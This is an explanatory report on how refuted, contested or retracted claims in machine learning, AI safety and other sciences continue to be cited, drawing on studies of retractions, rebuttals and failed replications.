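# How refuted claims in machine learning and AI safety keep being cited

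## What counts as refuted, and what a citation shows

*Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014) described a document-embedding method, now known as Doc2Vec, that turns a sentence or document into a list of numbers so that a program can compare it with others. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations, according to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that machine learning conferences open a track for refutations. Yet Mikolov has said publicly that Le's results were not reproducible.

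Later authors go on citing scientific papers that have been shown to be wrong. Some never saw the correction, others read it and disagreed, and many cite the paper for something the correction doesn't affect. Researchers have mostly studied this in fields outside computing, but it also happens in machine learning and AI safety. Measuring it requires judging separately whether the claim has been refuted and how the later author used it.

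### How much trouble a claim is in

A rebuttal is a public work that uses evidence or proof to argue that a specific published claim is wrong or overstated. Rebuttals vary widely in how much of the original claim they dispute.

The most formal outcome is retraction, in which a journal, a conference or the authors announce that readers should no longer rely on a paper. In 2010, *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism. Retractions are dated and publicly recorded, which makes them convenient for counting citations. But they are a poor guide to which machine learning claims have been refuted, because the largest conferences lack editorial boards that can remove a flawed paper, and authors there rarely withdraw one after acceptance.

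A replication fails when other people repeat the work and do not get the same result. For example, in *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues (2014) tried to match Doc2Vec's 92.6% accuracy on film reviews. They reached 88.73% with their own implementation and called the higher figure invalid. Terminology varies. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) reserve "replication" for re-creating results with code and "reproducibility" for an independent team reaching the same qualitative result. Either kind of failure can count against a claim, but running out of time does not. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) spent at most 40 hours trying to reproduce each of a set of highly cited AI studies. Their work on Doc2Vec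 took all 40 hours without producing anything to compare, so they graded it "no result", a separate category from "failed". Their attempt is therefore no evidence against Doc2Vec, and the doubt about its accuracy figure rests on other people's work.

A claim can also rest on a faulty proof. In "Privacy for Free", Dong and colleagues argued that condensing a dataset protects the privacy of the people in it. The work was named an outstanding paper at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied that the proof established nothing because one of its assumptions was stronger than its result, according to Schaeffer and colleagues.

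Smaller mathematical errors can also spread through later papers. Developers of language models sometimes draw *n* answers from a model and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. In a 2020 OpenAI paper on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues gave an exact formula for how far this selection shifts the model's output from its original distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence: log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Later work showed that the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, choosing the best of two changes nothing and the true divergence is zero, but the formula gives log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19. This refutes the formula as an equality, but not necessarily the findings of several well-known studies that relied on it to examine what happens when a model is optimized too strongly for a score. Schaeffer and colleagues know of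 nobody who has checked whether the correct value changes those findings.

Some rebuttals accept a result and confine it to special conditions. "Model collapse" is the idea that generative models will degrade quickly once they train on the output of earlier models, and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues did much to spread it. Gerstgrasser and others replied that the experiments behind it trained each new model on nothing but the previous model's output. With a more realistic mixture of real and synthetic data they found little or no degradation. The original finding survives under its own assumption, and the dispute is over the forecast people drew from it. (Gerstgrasser is also an author of *Position*, from which this account comes, so it is one party's version.)

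Finally there are live disputes, in which the rebuttal has itself met an answer.

### Refuted and contested claims

A claim is refuted when evidence contradicts its central statement and its defenders have not answered that evidence. It is contested when someone has answered a rebuttal with new evidence or a narrower definition. These terms can be hard to apply to a whole paper, as a 2025 dispute shows.

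In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and they took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which was written by the AI model Claude Opus. He objected that one puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers in a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on impossible tasks. He also objected that the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves for *n* disks, so large versions require answers longer than the models can output.

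The point about the boat is correct, but the point about length was initially based on a mistake. Lawsen's first version assumed that a model prints the complete list of moves again at every step, which would use up a limit of 64,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) at six or seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models print the list once. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens a move, eight disks take 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens, and the list does not reach the limit until 12 or 13 disks. Most models had failed before nine. Lawsen corrected the calculation and argued instead that the models were choosing to stop early.

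Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then reran both puzzles on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. Given only solvable crossings, the model solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that held four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time so that length could no longer be the obstacle, and the model still had trouble at around eight disks. On this evidence, the River Crossing part of the Apple claim is refuted and the Tower of Hanoi part is contested. Each statement needs its own grade, because a paper usually makes several, and some can be refuted while others hold up. A claim about the models of early 2025 can also go out of date without having been wrong when it appeared.

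Lawsen later described the reply as a joke filled with errors, The Decoder reported, but many readers had taken it seriously. Shin (2025), writing up a machine learning journal club in November, first presented it as genuine work by Anthropic researchers, then posted a correction six days later after a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake. A faulty rebuttal can therefore be cited uncritically, just as a faulty claim can. Serious critics also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues initially reported that the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence against adversarial attacks was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

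The main reason to separate "refuted" from "contested" claims is that pooling them overstates the amount of error and treats every critic as correct. Repeating a refuted claim as fact is a mistake, whatever the reason. An author who repeats a contested claim without mentioning the dispute has left something out, but may have read the rebuttal and judged it weak, perhaps rightly.

A few claims don't fit this classification because their key terms are undefined, so they can be criticised but not refuted. Carlini complained in 2020 that InstaHide, a method for hiding private training images, came with no definition of "private", so no attack could count as breaking it.

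### What a citation can mean

An author may cite a paper because the argument depends on its claim, or only to use its dataset or code, sketch the history of the topic, or disagree with it. The Doc2Vec paper is cited for very different reasons. Lau and Baldwin (2016), in *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation*, noted that others had struggled to reproduce the original results, but found that the method works robustly when trained on large collections of text. Someone who cites the paper for the method is not relying on the disputed accuracy figure.

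Researchers in language processing have sorted citations for years. A common scheme, which *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) sets out, has three classes: background, use of a method, tool or dataset, and comparison of results. Open criticism is uncommon under any scheme. Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, extracted 8,260 citation claims from 127 papers in one subfield of computer vision and allowed more than one label per claim. About half were neutral, 2,489 used the cited work as a benchmark, 1,474 adopted it, and only 723 criticised it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, studied human-written citations in 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 and classed 19% as contrasting, 21% as supporting and 60% as merely mentioning the cited work. The contrasting share is larger than the critical share in the computer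 vision study, but it includes any baseline that the new paper improves on, and a paper can beat an older system's score without disputing what was reported about that system.

The large neutral class needs care because a background sentence can do the most damage. Most schemes count "Language models are known to do X", followed by a citation, as neutral, but the sentence presents the claim as settled. Tracking a refuted claim therefore requires a narrower set of distinctions, based on the sentence that contains the citation and the sentences around it. The title of the cited paper is not enough. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) reports an experiment on automatic classification in which knowing the topics of the citing and cited papers narrowed down the purpose of a citation but did not settle it, and knowing who wrote them barely helped.

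A citation is claim-relevant if it uses the disputed claim itself rather than the paper's dataset, code, method or place in history. A claim-relevant citation is uncritical if it treats the claim as sound and mentions no rebuttal or retraction. It is aware if it mentions the rebuttal or retraction, even if the citing author sides with the original claim. The uncritical share is the fraction of claim-relevant citations in a given period that are uncritical.

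Suppose a refuted paper receives 100 citations in the first year after its rebuttal. Sixty are for its dataset or its place in history. The other 40 use the refuted claim, 30 of them uncritically and 10 with awareness of the rebuttal. Two years later, the dataset has become popular.

| Invented figures | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| All citations | 100 | 160 |
| For the dataset or history | 60 | 120 |
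| Claim-relevant | 40 | 40 |
| Uncritical | 30 | 10 |
| Uncritical share | 30/40 = 75% | 10/40 = 25% |

Most people who still discuss the claim have taken the rebuttal into account, but the top row alone would suggest that the field believes the claim more than ever. Dividing by all 100 citations would understate belief in the claim. It gives 30% for the first year, although three in four authors who used the claim that year took it at face value.

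Real citation counts mislead on a similar scale. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.4 million places where scientific papers cite foundation models, the large pretrained models that others adapt for their own work. It separated papers that ran or customized a model from papers that only mentioned one. Over the preceding five years, counting citations would have overstated use by 160%, or 2.6 papers counted for every one that used a model. The study measured the use of tools, not belief in claims, so the figure does not carry over directly, but in both cases a paper can cite something without depending on it.

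In the survey behind *Status drives how we cite* (2020), authors likewise rated 53.6% of their references as having had at most a minor influence on their work. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, from 6.2% for a paper with a single citation to 20.6% for one with 10,000. Even a paper as famous as Doc2Vec would therefore have had no major influence on most of the work that cites it.

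Criticism doesn't reliably reduce how often a paper is cited, either. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) found that papers in *Physical Review Letters* that drew a formal critical comment have more citations on average than other papers from the same year. This may be partly because prominent papers attract critics. *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature* (2021) made a fairer comparison, between papers that someone had cited in disagreement and papers with the same number of citations at that point. It found little or no difference in their citations the following year.

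### Where the two fields publish

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, because review is faster than at journals and more people notice the result. NeurIPS alone received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Most researchers also post their papers on arXiv, a public repository that does not peer-review papers and lets authors add a corrected version while the old one stays available. AI safety research also appears at these conferences and on arXiv, but a good part of it appears in reports on AI laboratories' own websites, and in posts on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site that restricts who may post. Objections on the forums often appear in the comments directly under the post, where its readers can easily see them. Someone who follows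 only formal references may never see them, because forum authors cite one another with ordinary web links, and citation databases built from academic papers record few of those.

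## How retracted papers are cited: large counts and readings of citing passages

A retraction is the clearest correction a published paper can receive. It covers the whole paper, and PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, labels the paper as retracted. If authors overlook retractions, they will probably also overlook a rebuttal that exists only as another paper or a blog post.

Researchers who count citations find that retracted papers lose more than half of them, compared with similar papers that remain in good standing. But when researchers read the passages that cite retracted papers, they find that only about one in twenty mentions the retraction.

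### How far citations fall

Citations to a typical paper climb for a few years and then decline, and the average retraction comes two to four years after publication. Some retracted papers would therefore have lost citations even without the retraction, so researchers compare each one with one or more control papers of similar age.

*Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) compared citations of biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006 with citations of the papers published just before and just after each one. Across 677 retractions, annual citations fell by 65% relative to these controls, according to a summary in The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog on academic publishing. The fall was 50% in the first year and 72% by the tenth.

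Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, covered all fields of science and matched papers more closely. They compared each retracted paper with papers from the same field and publication year whose yearly citations had followed nearly the same path up to the retraction. Citations to the retracted papers fell by about as much whether the authors had requested the retraction after finding their own error or someone else had exposed the problem. The authors' earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their yearly citations when someone else had exposed the problem, but showed no significant loss when the authors had reported it themselves.

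More recent samples are larger and give similar results. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, paired about 3,000 retracted papers with papers drawn at random from the same journal and year. The retracted papers fell from 4.85 citations a year to 1.93, while the controls rose from 3.88 to 4.73. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, matched 11,788 retracted papers in the same way. In the five years before retraction, they received about 1.3 times as many citations as their controls. One year after retraction they received 0.66 times as many, and two years after, 0.47 times as many.

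| Study | Retracted papers | Fall in yearly citations relative to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | 677, biomedical | 50% in year one, 72% by year ten |
| Lu and colleagues | Drawn from 1,423, all fields | 82–86% after five or more years |
| Kühberger and colleagues | About 3,000, from PubMed | 67% over up to five years |
| Mohasel Arjomandi | 11,788 | 49% after one year, 64% after two |

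The percentages in the last two rows follow from the published averages if we assume that, without the retractions, citations to the retracted papers would have changed in the same way as citations to the controls.

How far citations fall after a retraction also depends on the reason for it. Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues (2016), in *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact*, divided each paper's citations after retraction by its citations before. The median ratio was 1.12 for controls, 0.5 for papers retracted for plagiarism or honest error, 0.33 for falsified or fabricated work, and 0.23 for misconduct cases that the media had covered.

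Well-known findings may also be easier to retract than obscure ones. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, derived this prediction from a model in which news of a retraction spreads by word of mouth, and only to people who already know the claim, since it is irrelevant to anyone else. They tested the prediction on 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015, with 651,829 controls matched on year, journal or conference, discipline and number of citations up to the retraction.

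Over the next five years, the most cited papers lost the most citations. This is almost guaranteed, because a paper that would have had 100 more citations can lose more than a paper that would have had one. The evidence from proportional losses was weaker. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost a larger share than papers with one to eight (p = 0.03), but neither group differed significantly from the papers in between. Proportional loss is biased the other way, since a paper that would have had only one more citation can easily lose 100%.

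A 2026 preprint by Studd and colleagues found that retraction had no effect on citations. The study followed more than 170 articles by one author, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*. The Scientist reported that citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, then declined at a similar rate whether or not the journal had issued a notice. The notices came an average of five years after publication, around the time citations were peaking. The result suggests that slow retractions may do little to reduce citations, but one author's papers are weaker evidence than the larger samples.

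### How authors cite a paper after its retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched the full text of about two million openly available biomedical articles for citations to all 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020. They found 48,134 citing passages, each a sentence or a table cell. Of these, 13,252 came from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, and only 722 of those (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors who acknowledged it mostly cited the retracted paper as related work or as an example of problematic science.

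Leaving out citations from the year of retraction excludes some, but not all, of the articles that were already with a publisher when the notice appeared. If a journal retracts a paper in December, researchers who cite it in an article published in January could hardly have known. Publication delay therefore explains some of the passages that don't mention the retraction, but it can't explain many of them, because biomedical journals usually take only four to eight months from submission to publication.

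The 5.4% is also in line with earlier, smaller studies, most of which found rates between 1% and 8%. The exceptions are mainly studies of notorious papers. Among 200 citations to two retracted Covid-19 papers, 95 mentioned the retraction. For Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010, the rate rose from 38.2% in 2005–2010 to 71.7% in 2011–2018.

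A citation count alone can mislead, as it does for Wakefield's paper. The paper was cited 642 times in the 12 years before its full retraction and 867 times in the 12 years after, and Kühberger and colleagues use it as an example of how little a retraction can achieve. But in the later citing passages that researchers have read, most authors mentioned the retraction. Automated labels would not have shown this, since Scite, which classifies citations by software, labelled only eight of all the paper's citations as contrasting.

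Authors who cite less famous retracted papers seldom mention the retraction. In *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024) reviewed 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, small molecules that researchers study as possible signs of disease. They examined 478 citations made after retraction to a random tenth of these papers, and found that 19 (4%) noted the retraction. Most of the citing articles mentioned the retracted work in their introduction or discussion, but 14 used it in their methods, and one of these used the retracted data in a new analysis.

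Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read fewer passages and judged their tone. From 987 retracted papers in the database of the publisher Elsevier, they chose the 15 with more than ten citations between January 2015 and March 2016, and were able to read 238 of the citing documents. The large majority were positive, meaning that the authors treated the retracted paper as legitimate work and used its findings to support their own. These 15 are extreme cases, because Bar-Ilan and Halevi chose them for being cited so often. They still show how much the response varies:

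- A paper on leadership had been retracted for falsified results, and its retraction notice was long and detailed. All 23 citing documents that they could read were positive.
- A study of rats fed on genetically modified maize had caused a public controversy. Nine of 23 citing documents were negative and six were positive.
- A computing paper on dividing brain scans into regions was withdrawn at its authors' request because it closely resembled an earlier conference paper by other people. Its citations rose after the retraction, and none of the articles citing it also cited the original.

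In the brain-scan case, later authors credited the wrong people, but they did not necessarily rely on anything false.

A random sample gives a better idea of the ordinary retracted paper. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from nearly 53,000 that had been retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 in OpenAlex, an open citation database. Works published a year or more after the retraction cited 212 of the 397, or 53%. The median paper had one such citation. A single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total, so the average for a sample like this depends heavily on one or two famous cases.

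Gracia also had an AI model examine how some of these citations used the retracted paper. The model confirmed 24 of 32 citations, four too few to pass a quality check set in advance, mainly because publishers' sites blocked access. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results. Gracia reports these as individual cases, not as a measured rate.

### Why both findings hold

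The counts show how many authors stopped citing a paper, and the passages show what the others wrote. Authors who hear of a retraction usually leave the paper out, so the passages don't include them. Suppose that 100 authors would have cited a paper. Sixty-five learn of the retraction and drop it, two cite it with a warning, and 33 cite it as if it were still valid. Citations fall by 65%, and only two of the remaining 35, about 6%, mention the retraction. Both percentages are close to the real ones, even though two-thirds of the authors in this example knew about the retraction.

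The same problem affects the uncritical share. If authors who accept a correction stop citing the paper, they no longer add to either the uncritical citations or the total, so the share can stay high while belief in the claim collapses. A study of corrections therefore needs to report the number of claim-relevant citations as well as the share that are uncritical.

Some apparent disagreements come from comparing totals instead of changes. Zhu and colleagues concluded that retraction did not reduce citations, partly because papers kept accumulating citations after retraction, but a running total cannot fall. They also found no significant difference between retracted papers and controls in citations after retraction. However, the odds that a paper was cited more after the retraction date than before it were 38% lower for retracted papers than for controls, which points to a real decline.

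In a comment at The Scholarly Kitchen, Furman explained a similar conflict with another study. Papers that are later retracted tend to start with more citations than their neighbours. If such a paper drops from ten citations a year to four while its neighbour stays at four, the totals after retraction are equal, even though the retracted paper's citation rate has fallen by 60%.

Articles that cite a paper after its retraction tend to be further from its topic than those that cite it before. In *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, Woo and Walsh analysed citations to 2,123 retracted papers, using a language model to measure how much each citing article differed in topic from the retracted paper. The pattern was stronger when the retracted paper had appeared in a prestigious journal. Woo and Walsh take this as a sign that some authors rely on a journal's reputation instead of reading closely.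 The effect of distance is small, though. One standard deviation of extra distance raised the chance that a citation came after the retraction by about one percentage point, from a base of 38%.

Poor labelling may account for more of these citations. Many researchers work from downloaded copies and have little reason to check the publisher's page again. That page may not show the retraction either. In October 2022, Kühberger and colleagues found that the website of the journal *Science* still did not mark one heavily cited paper as retracted, 15 years after the retraction. The notice appeared only in the downloadable file.

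Although each retraction reduces citations to the retracted paper, the number of articles that cite retracted work is growing. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer counted 674 such articles in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024. Their counts amount to 0.18% of the field's articles in 2005 and about 1.4% in 2024, although they give the later share as 1.69%. There is now far more retracted work to cite, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that authors have become more careless. Mohasel Arjomandi calculated that journals issued first retraction notices for 13,210 papers in 2023, more than in any earlier year.

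Online attention follows a different pattern from citations. According to Mohasel Arjomandi's summary, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) found that retracted papers get more online attention than comparable papers and that retraction does little to reduce it. Memon and colleagues used scores from Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research in the news, blogs and social media, and found that attention peaks around the month of the retraction. Papers with more earlier citations got more attention. Much of the attention around the retraction presumably comes from people sharing news of it, so a peak then can be a sign that the correction is spreading.

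### Limits, and the case of computer science

None of these studies measures the uncritical share directly. Their acknowledgement rates are fractions of all citations, including those that use a retracted paper only for its method or to show that a topic exists. Furman's example is authors who cite Hwang's fabricated stem cell papers only to note the importance of stem cell research. Budd, Coble and Anderson (2011), quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen, found that 78% of the citations they analysed were in a literature review or other background passage, and 16% made substantive use of the retracted paper. Those figures don't show how many of the background passages repeated the retracted claim. Mohasel Arjomandi suggests that collections of citing passages could be used to determine the uncritical share. One such collection is Joseph's SaneCite census (2026), which covers 22,553 retracted biomedical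 papers.

Failing to mention a retraction is also weak evidence that the citing author didn't know about it. And a retracted claim isn't always refuted, since a plagiarized or duplicated result may be correct. In the sample that Shuai and colleagues classified by reason, more than a quarter of the retractions were for plagiarism or duplicate publication, about 24% were for honest error, and about 23% were for falsification or fabrication.

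Comparing retracted papers with controls may overstate the effect of retraction. Retracted papers have serious flaws that their controls lack, and experts who notice these flaws may stop citing a paper without ever seeing a retraction notice. The sharp drop in citations in the first year suggests that the notice itself causes much of the decline, but public criticism often arrives at about the same time.

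There is very little evidence for computer science. Shuai and colleagues found 0.17 retractions per 10,000 computer science papers in the Web of Science between 1980 and 2014, the second-lowest rate of 22 fields. The rate in molecular biology and genetics was 2.1, about 12 times as high. The rate depends heavily on which retractions a study counts. IEEE, a large publisher of engineering and computing research, retracted thousands of meeting abstracts in 2010 and 2011, and Memon and colleagues removed bulk retractions of this kind from their data.

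None of these studies gives a separate figure for how often computer scientists cite retracted papers. The closest figure is from engineering, where authors kept citing 156 of 238 retracted papers (66%), according to Hsiao and Schneider's review of earlier work. Even a larger sample of retracted computing papers would leave out errors that only a rebuttal or a failed replication has exposed, neither of which puts a label on the original paper. Kühberger and colleagues note that failed replications seem to reduce citations much less than retractions do, if they reduce them at all.

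## Rebutted and unreplicated papers that were never retracted

Journals retract only a small fraction of the papers that turn out to be wrong. More often, critics publish a rebuttal or report a failed replication, and the original paper stays available with no notice attached. Almost every correction in machine learning takes this form, so rebutted papers are a closer comparison for the field than retracted ones. Outside computing, rebuttals and failed replications reduce citations far less than retractions do. Most studies detected no drop in citations, and the largest study of failed replications found a drop of about 14%.

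### Seven fisheries papers

In *Do rebuttals affect future science?* (2011), Banobi, Branch and Hilborn studied seven fisheries papers from *Nature* and *Science* that had drawn published rebuttals. According to *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, an F1000 blog post about the study, the seven papers had 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals had 323. The originals had been in print longer, but they still averaged 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals.

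Banobi and colleagues also graded how citing authors treated the dispute. The Scholarly Kitchen describes their scale, which ran from rejecting the rebuttal, through neutral mentions of a controversy, to agreeing with it. They had to add a category for authors who cited a rebuttal as if it supported the paper it criticised. Articles that cited a rebuttal were mostly neutral about the original, while articles that cited only the original accepted it uncritically. Of the nearly 3,000 citations to the originals, 5% were critical. Support for the originals held steady over time, and none of them showed a decline in citations after the rebuttals. Banobi and colleagues had expected the citations to become more negative, and the originals to be cited less than other articles from the same journal and year.

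Rebuttals in other journals were more likely to be cited than those in *Nature* and *Science*. They were longer, averaging 7.2 pages compared with 1.7, and probably reached more people working on the subject.

Seven papers is a small sample, and Branch and Hilborn were not neutral observers. Between them they had written four of the rebuttals to one of the papers, a 2006 *Science* article by Worm and colleagues. That article argued that losing marine species reduces the benefits people get from the oceans. It also projected that everything then being fished would have collapsed by 2048. The press release emphasized this projection, and the rebuttals attacked it.

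Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, later read the relevant passages in 664 articles that cited Worm's paper. Only 73 (11%) mentioned the 2048 projection. About 40% cited the paper for biodiversity and its benefits, its main subject, and 39% for the collapse of fisheries in general. Most approving citations were therefore for something other than the projection.

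Authors who knew the subject tended to leave out the projection. Worm and his co-authors mentioned it in only one of their 55 later articles that cited the paper. It appeared in 28% of articles with a single author but in 2% of those with ten or more, perhaps because a larger team is more likely to include someone who has heard of the dispute. Articles in journals from distant fields, such as business and religion, were also disproportionately likely to mention it. Branch recorded whether an article mentioned the projection, not whether it endorsed it, so 11% is an upper limit on the share that repeated it uncritically.

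By then the two sides had largely reconciled. Worm and Hilborn met for a radio interview, decided their public fight was helping nobody, and assembled a group to reanalyse the data. In 2009 the group reported that fishing was at or below sustainable levels in seven of ten well-studied ecosystems. Researchers kept citing the 2006 paper, which had 799 citations by January 2013.

### Critical letters

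Critics tend to choose prominent papers, so other articles from the same journal and year are only a rough comparison for a rebutted paper. A closer comparison is with unrebutted papers that had about as many citations when the rebuttal appeared.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, made this comparison for papers that had drawn critical letters. Each letter criticises a specific paper, and journals usually print it after editorial or peer review, under a heading such as "comment" or "matters arising". The researchers studied more than 3,000 letters from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* family of physics journals, and left out papers that journals later retracted. The criticised papers were prominent. In *PNAS*, the average one ranked above about 68% of comparable papers in early citations.

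For each target, Chen and colleagues looked for a control from the same journal and field, published at about the same time, with nearly as many citations when the letter appeared. They then divided each paper's citation total three years later by its total at the time of the letter, so a paper that went from 10 citations to 40 scored 4. Citations to targets and controls grew about equally in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review Letters*. In the other *Physical Review* journals, citations to the targets grew slightly more, but this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Researchers whose papers had been criticised also didn't publish less afterwards or receive fewer citations for their later work.

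Few authors who cited a target seem to have known about the letter. In the first years after a letter appeared in one of the general journals, only about 10% of citations to the target came with a citation to the letter. The share was about 15% for the physics journals, and both shares later declined. Authors who cited both tended to work on closely related topics. Among articles citing a *Nature* target, those that also cited the letter were on average closer in topic to the target than 59% of the rest, compared with 50% expected by chance. The difference is modest, and Chen and colleagues judged topics only from titles, but it agrees with the pattern Woo and Walsh found for retracted papers.

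Chen and colleagues conclude that most citing authors never saw the letters. Some may have read a letter and rightly ignored it. Most letters dispute a method or an interpretation, and the original authors often publish a reply. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of recent *PNAS* letters by hand and found that only 65% were valid instances of criticism. But many letters did contain new data or a partial replication, and the replies attracted even less notice than the letters, so good replies probably don't explain the result. Still, many of the claims were contested rather than refuted.

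### Failed replications

A failed replication is usually more serious for a claim than an objection in a letter. For *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2021) collected 204 economics papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. They relied on the replicators' own verdicts, which were negative for 111 papers, positive for 41 and mixed for 52. They then searched about 112,000 other papers for controls of the same age and field that had received nearly the same number of citations each year until the replication appeared.

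In a revised version of their paper, Coupé and Reed (2022) illustrate their matching with a paper that received 2, 5 and 8 citations in successive years. Candidate A received 1, 4 and 10, and candidate B received 2, 6 and 7. All three have 15 citations, but A differs from the paper by 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 citations and B by 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so B is the better match. For a paper with 15 citations, the stricter of their two percentage rules allows a total difference of 2, so only B qualifies. The looser rule allows 4, so both qualify.

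Matching compares a replicated paper's citations with those of similar papers that nobody tried to replicate. But a replication may bring a paper new readers whatever its result, which could hide any loss of citations caused by a failure. Coupé and Reed therefore used difference-in-differences. They measured the difference in citations between each replicated paper and its controls, then compared this difference between the papers that failed to replicate and the other replicated papers.

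Suppose that two papers and their controls all receive 10 citations a year. Then one paper fails a replication and the other passes. Afterwards the controls receive 12 citations a year, the failed paper 13 and the successful paper 15. The failed paper is one citation a year ahead of its controls and the successful paper is three ahead, so failing led to two fewer citations a year than passing. Someone who looked only at the failed paper would see its citations rise from 10 to 13 a year and conclude that the replication had done it no harm.

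In the real data, Coupé and Reed found no such citation penalty. By their preferred estimates, replicated papers received between 0.5 and 2 more citations a year than their controls. Papers with negative replications received from 0.4 fewer to 1.7 more citations a year than those with positive or mixed ones, and nearly all of these estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Following the papers for five years instead of three did not change the results.

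This is weak evidence about famous papers, because close matches are hard to find for a paper with hundreds of citations. Under the strictest matching rule, only 74 of the 204 papers remained in the main sample. The typical one had about six citations when its replication appeared, so its citations had little room to fall.

Psychology has better-known cases. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published attempts to repeat 100 psychology experiments, and only 36% gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) examined 95 of these replications and found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (Von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 of the original articles, all from 2008. Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to successful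 ones, but the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) combined part of the psychology project with similar projects in economics and on social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Among the 80 papers in the sample, those that failed to replicate averaged 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that replicated.

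That figure reflects which papers become popular, since the failed papers were already ahead by roughly 15 citations a year before anyone had tried to repeat them. How authors reacted to the correction shows up only in the change after the replications, when the gap narrowed by an estimated 1.2 citations a year, again indistinguishable from zero. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though their data can't test this.

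*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) did find a decline. It covered 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, many more than the earlier psychology studies had. It compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number expected from its age, publication year and earlier citations, rather than with the citations of control papers. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% below the expected 24.1, and the shortfall grew with time.

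These results are more compatible than they look. Clark and colleagues calculated that their method needs about 100 failed papers to detect the immediate drop reliably. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample of 80 papers included only 40 failures, and the psychology project had roughly 60. The follow-up was also short. The *Nature* and *Science* replications came out in 2018, and the data for those papers ended a year later. If citations decline slowly after a failed replication, a small study that stops early will probably miss it. Von Hippel's estimate is also a decline, of 5% to 9%.

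Clark and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of a failed replication from other changes over the same years. Psychologists became more suspicious of small experiments during the 2010s, and a finding that fails to replicate has often met other criticism too. The immediate drop disappeared in one of Clark and colleagues' alternative models, although the gradual decline remained in all of them. The effect of the replications themselves could well be smaller than 14%.

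### What authors wrote after a failure

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read a sample of articles that cited the failed papers after the replications appeared, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. Von Hippel found that fewer than 3% of the articles citing the original psychology studies also cited the replication.

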